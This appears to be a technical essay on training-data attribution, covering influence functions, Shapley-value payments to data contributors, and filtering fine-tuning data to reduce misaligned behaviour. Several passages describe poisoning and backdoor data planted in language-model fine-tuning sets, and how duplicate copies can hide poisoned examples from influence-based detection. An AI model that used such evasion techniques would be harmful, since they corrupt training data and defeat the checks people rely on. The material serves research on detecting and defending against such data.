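Influential sentences often resembled direct examples in structure. They at least partly met the structural conditions for a phenomenon a median of 4.7 times as often as matched random sentences. Their vocabulary overlap with the test sentences was only 15–33% higher than that of the random sentences, and about half that of the sentences BM25 chose.

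The two studies used different corpora and models, and results for a list of 60,000 sentences may not hold for a top ten. The retraining results therefore don't prove that K-FAC's misses in *Under the Influence* were influential, but they are a good reason not to treat K-FAC's 30% on reflexive pronouns as its share of correct attributions.

### How far the methods agree

The choice of test would be less urgent if several attribution methods agreed on which examples matter. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then compared how 12 methods scored 1,000 random training documents. The methods were based on gradients, internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words.

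Methods that used different kinds of information mostly disagreed. Gradient methods and text embeddings had negligible rank correlation. The two embedding models agreed well with each other, but the gradient methods had little rank correlation with an influence function that used the inverse Hessian.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The gradient methods and the influence function did much better on this test. The researchers conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the ranking of the full dataset, and suggest that this explains why different methods often do similarly well in applications.

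For a single query, a full ranking is just the order of every pair. If Kendall's rank correlation is τ, two methods agree on a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, so when τ is close to zero they agree on only about half. But the pairwise test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative. If one method's ranking is the exact reverse of another's, the fitted model predicts every pair correctly. Its accuracy is therefore about (1 + |τ|)/2, and an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a τ of either 0.5 or −0.5.

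High pairwise accuracy with a negligible average rank correlation suggests that the two methods ranked documents similarly for some queries and in roughly the opposite order for others. Someone using the method that needs less compute in place of the influence function would then sometimes remove the most helpful documents instead of the most harmful ones. A fitted weight could correct the order, but fitting it requires influence-function scores for the same query.

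## What a score can justify doing

How accurate a score needs to be depends on what someone does with it. A bad score wastes a few seconds for a person checking labels, but it could reduce a contributor's income if payments are based on scores. The table lists what five common decisions depend on and how much of that information an influence score provides.

| Use | What the decision needs | What an influence score supplies | What is missing |
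|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | The quality of the next model if trained on the chosen set | The effect of slightly more weight on each example in the present model | Overlap between the chosen examples, and the effect of a full training run |
| Finding mislabelled examples | The probability that a label is wrong | A sign that an example is hard to fit | Little, if a person checks the labels |
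| Removing data behind unwanted behaviour | The change in the behaviour's frequency after removing the whole set | A ranking by estimated effect on some sampled replies | The joint effect, and the cost of losing useful data |
| Paying contributors | An amount for each contributor | A relative score for each example | The size of the fund, a rule for dividing it, and protection against cheating |
| Claims about how models generalise | Whether a kind of text causes an ability | A list of texts that may matter for some queries | Models trained without those texts |

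### Choosing training data

Selecting the examples with the highest scores assumes that their benefits add up. Suppose A and B are near-copies with scores of 10 and 9, and C has a score of 6. The two highest-scoring examples are A and B, but if B adds almost nothing once A is in the training set, they are worth about 10 together, while A and C are worth 16.

Results on general benchmarks have been modest. When Jiao and colleagues selected data for MMLU in 2025, LESS did no better than the best of three random draws, and a simple measure based on activations beat both. In 2026, Chen, Qi and colleagues selected better data with the compressed proxies they built than with ready-made small models, but that comparison doesn't show how much either improves on random selection.

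Selection has a much clearer effect on a single narrow behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, which made about 45% of its replies to other questions misaligned. They then sorted the examples by influence on misaligned replies, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points lower for the least influential tenth and about 20 points higher for the most influential. The rate mostly rose with influence in between, so the scores were useful for more than identifying a few extreme examples.

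Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, so comparing a selected subset only with the full dataset would have been misleading here. Some of the difference between subsets also came from how well the model learned the task itself. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

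*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses influence functions to trace a robot's successes and failures to the human demonstrations it learned from, then uses the results to decide which demonstrations to keep.

### Labels that a person can check

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, 200 of which are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 500. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten errors. If a ranking by self-influence puts 120 of the errors in the top 500, the reviewer can correct those 120 labels even if the scores don't predict the effect of retraining.

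The influence ranking still has to find more errors than a simpler ranking does. If sorting by loss finds 115 of the errors, five more corrections may not justify computing a gradient for every example. Both methods can also miss wrong labels that the network has memorised. The survey by Deng and colleagues cites an argument that influence functions rank training examples as unimportant when the model predicts them confidently, and a large network can become confident about a wrong label.

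### Removing data behind an unwanted behaviour

Paulo and colleagues also removed data from the career-advice set and retrained, using 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order for each filter. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. They also ranked the examples with WildGuard, the safety classifier, as a baseline. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

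The examples were therefore not interchangeable, and the influence scores reflected a difference that harmfulness ratings mostly did not. But the filter was a poor repair. Every example in the set was bad advice, and a developer who knew that would discard the whole set rather than accept a model that is misaligned 40% of the time.

A more realistic dataset mixes good and bad advice. When half the data was good, WildGuard separated them almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, so recognising bad examples is evidently a different task from finding the ones that most affect the model.

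The scores also depended on the model. Among models fine-tuned on the career and education advice, two models' scores were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own.

A second experiment gives less reason for confidence in influence functions. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how often it gave misaligned replies.

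| Method | Risky examples removed | Ordinary examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more risky examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Its 1.8-point advantage over random removal could also be due to chance. Each rate comes from 800 replies, so the difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, even ignoring variation between training runs. The judge, which read each example and scored it, did best, but the test was easy for it because the two sources looked so different.

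None of the methods worked well for broader habits. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples was mostly no better than removing random ones, and refusing harmful requests was the only behaviour they could reliably filter out. Only about 0.2% of the documents used "valid" together with words like "feelings", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of replies with bold text.

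Their best explanation is that an earlier stage of training had already taught the model to act as an assistant, and that fine-tuning on almost any data brings out the habits that go with this role. Training only on coding problems did produce many of the same habits. If this explanation is right, the ranking was bound to mislead, because every ranking has a top 10%, even when removing any 10% of the data would change nothing. The researchers could have foreseen this from an accurate prediction of the size of the effect, but not from a ranking alone.

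The experiment used a cut-down version of OLMo's usual fine-tuning, and only 49% of the resulting model's replies counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published model. Some of the habits may be easier to filter from a full training run. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a more successful case. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Filtering out the data that a probe flagged and repeating the training significantly reduced this behaviour.

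In each successful case, the model seems to have learned the behaviour during the training stage under study. A developer can check this before computing any scores by testing the model from just before that stage. If that earlier model already shows the behaviour, filtering the later data is unlikely to remove it.

The unit of removal may matter too. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found standard influence functions ineffective at identifying harmful training records, and adapted the method to find and suppress individual harmful tokens instead.

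### A filter that removes one example in a hundred

Suppose a developer has 100,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 500 teach the model to comply with harmful requests. The developer removes the 1,000 examples with the highest influence scores, and 400 of them are among those 500.

Of the examples the filter removed, 40% were harmful, compared with 0.5% for random removal. It caught 80% of the harmful data and removed 600 useful examples, or 0.6% of the useful data. However, 100 harmful examples remain. In an earlier fine-tuning test, 20 harmful examples were enough to make a model comply with about 90% of harmful requests, so filtering may hardly change the model's behaviour.

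Removing more of the top-ranked data brings diminishing returns. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues used LESS to search for harmful examples planted in Llama-2-7B's fine-tuning data. The planted examples made up 90% of the top 10 results, 42.5% of the top 100 and 24% of the top 250. Removing the top 250 instead of the top 100 would therefore catch about 17 more harmful examples but discard about 133 others. For planted backdoor examples, the share was only 12% even in the top 10.

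To find out whether the filter works, the developer has to retrain the model. A fair test compares four training sets: all the data, the filtered data, the data without 1,000 random examples, and the data without the 1,000 examples that an ordinary safety classifier rates worst. The test prompts should differ from those used to compute the scores. The developer should also test the abilities that the 600 useful examples might have supported. If many of those examples were safe answers to medical questions, for example, an average over general benchmarks could hide the loss.

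Suppose the unfiltered model complies with 12% of harmful requests, the developer wants to detect a fall of four percentage points, and the standard deviation between training runs is two points. By the earlier formula, a four-point fall would equal two standard errors with 8(2/4)² = 2 runs per training set. About four runs per set would give an 80% chance of detecting it, so the whole comparison would take 16 fine-tuning runs. If the compliance rate is 12% after random removal, 10% with the classifier and 7% with the influence filter, the developer has a good reason to use the influence filter.

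This test is a good answer to many of the objections to influence functions. The scores might use the wrong curvature and predict the effect of a change nobody wants to make, but if the retrained model behaves better and keeps its other abilities, the filter worked. The test justifies using that filter on that model, but it doesn't show that any particular example was harmful or that the scores would work on another model. Sixteen runs are also practical only for fine-tuning, not for pretraining a large model.

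### Paying contributors

Filtering data requires only a useful ranking of examples, but paying contributors also requires amounts. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 rank three contributors in the same order as scores of 97, 2 and 1. If £1,000 is divided in proportion to the scores, the first set gives them £500, £300 and £200, and the second gives them £970, £20 and £10. A test that checks only ranks, such as the LDS, can't show which division is right.

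A separate problem is that leave-one-out effects need not add up to the model's value. In the earlier example of two documents, each contributor would get nothing if either document is enough, and each could claim the whole value if both are necessary.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, answers a different question. It measures how much a contributor adds to a set of other contributors, averaged over the possible sets (coalitions):

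βᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [F(S with i) − F(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where n is the number of contributors, F(S) is the measurement on a model trained with coalition S, and the sum covers every coalition that excludes i. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size, so each size gets equal weight. The values always add up to F(everyone) − F(nobody). In both two-document cases, each contributor gets half.

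Shapley values seem a sensible way to divide a reward, but they don't predict the effect of withdrawing a document. In the first case, a contributor with a Shapley value of one half could withdraw without changing the model.

Exact Shapley values require a model for every coalition, which means more than a million models for 20 contributors. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) sample coalitions instead of trying them all. They also avoid retraining from scratch by removing many of the finished model's weights and briefly fine-tuning the smaller model on each sampled coalition's data. Each coalition took 10 to 23 minutes, 5 to 19 times faster than full retraining.

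The tests covered three image generators, each with its own measure of quality. The first had 20 simulated contributors, one for each class of image, and was judged on how clear and varied its images were. The second had 50 celebrities as contributors and was judged on demographic diversity, and the third had 258 artists and was judged on aesthetic quality. The table gives the LDS measured against models retrained from scratch on half the contributors.

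| Method | Image classes | Celebrities | Artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley estimate | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Influence function, renormalised | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Best simple similarity or quality score | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The Shapley estimates did best on all three, although for the celebrities they were only slightly better than comparing pixels. The influence methods were at a disadvantage because they averaged effects on individual images, while the test measured a property of the whole collection.

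Lin and colleagues argue that Shapley values can directly quantify each contributor's reward because they add up to the model's total utility. This property fixes the total, but a high LDS is little evidence that each share is the right size. The short fine-tuning is another source of error because it starts from a model trained on everyone's data. Anything the model retains from an excluded contributor can make that contributor's share look smaller.

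The value to be divided is also a choice. Under the diversity measure, the celebrities who received the largest shares tended to come from less common demographic groups, and a measure of image quality might have favoured others. Removing the top 40% of artists lowered the aesthetic score by only 1.86%, and the Shapley formula does not convert that drop into an amount of money. The shares also depend on the starting point, F(nobody). If it describes a pretrained model, the people whose work went into pretraining get no share.

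### Cheating and auditing

Once scores determine payments, contributors have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose two people each supply a document that is enough on its own to teach a model a fact. Each has a Shapley share of one half. If one of them submits a second copy under a false name, each of the three apparent contributors gets a third, so the person who submitted two copies gets two thirds.

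Copying has a different effect on influence scores. In the earlier example, a brand name appeared in two near-identical reviews. If there had been only one review, its influence score would have had a magnitude of 0.0098. Once a rival submits a copy, each review scores 0.0025, so the copier gains a small score and the original author loses about three quarters of theirs.

An attacker can also hide harmful data. A single review that teaches the model a rare word scores only 0.0098 because the model fits it almost perfectly, yet removing the review would change the word's weight by 0.99. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe simple poisoning attacks that would fool detection by ordinary influence functions but not by their rescaled version. Rescaling gives the correct 0.99 in this example, but if the attacker submits two copies of the review, each copy's rescaled score falls to 0.005 and both are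 hidden again.

Removing duplicates and verifying contributors' identities would prevent the crudest of these tricks, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The company that computes the scores may also cheat, for example by choosing the damping that minimizes its payments. An auditor with the model, the data and the settings could repeat the calculation, but this would only confirm the arithmetic. For the auditor to test the predictions, the company would have to publish its scores first. The auditor would then choose groups of contributors at random, retrain without them, and compare the size of each change with the prediction. Outsiders can rarely do any of this. Lin and colleagues note that attribution methods need the training data and the parameters, which may not be available for deployed models.

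Such an audit would catch scores that are wrong on average, but it could not confirm each payment, because most individual effects are too small to measure by retraining. One good outcome is enough to justify a filter, whereas a payment scheme depends on a separate claim about every contributor.

### Claims about how models generalise

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Laura Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters to compare the documents that influenced answers to factual questions with those that influenced answers to simple mathematical problems. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but usually not the answer to a mathematical problem. Many of the top documents for mathematical problems instead showed how to solve such problems, using formulas or code.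 A document also tended to have a similar influence on different mathematical problems of the same type.

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" infers that models learn general procedures from the highly ranked documents instead of looking up stored answers. These documents have similar influence across problems, which is good evidence for the inference because a stored answer should help with only one problem. But "drives" is a causal claim, and the evidence for it is a ranking of documents from a sample of the pretraining data. Documents containing the answers could also rank low because they are redundant, or be absent from the ranking because they were not in the sample.

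Retraining could separate these explanations. Researchers could train one model without the high-ranking procedural documents, another without documents that state the answers, and a third without random documents of similar length and subject. If only the first got worse at new problems, the case for procedural knowledge would be much stronger. This test would be extremely expensive for models this large, but Dai and colleagues have shown that it is possible for grammar with small models. Chen, Luo and Pan took a similar approach with the Pythia models in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They found that removing or adding a small fraction of high-influence samples significantly changed the emergence of interpretable attention heads, while random changes had no effect.

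Reading the top-ranked texts can also suggest an explanation that is only partly right. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each piece of bad advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong. But choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence did. They concluded that they could not convincingly explain what made the influential examples different.
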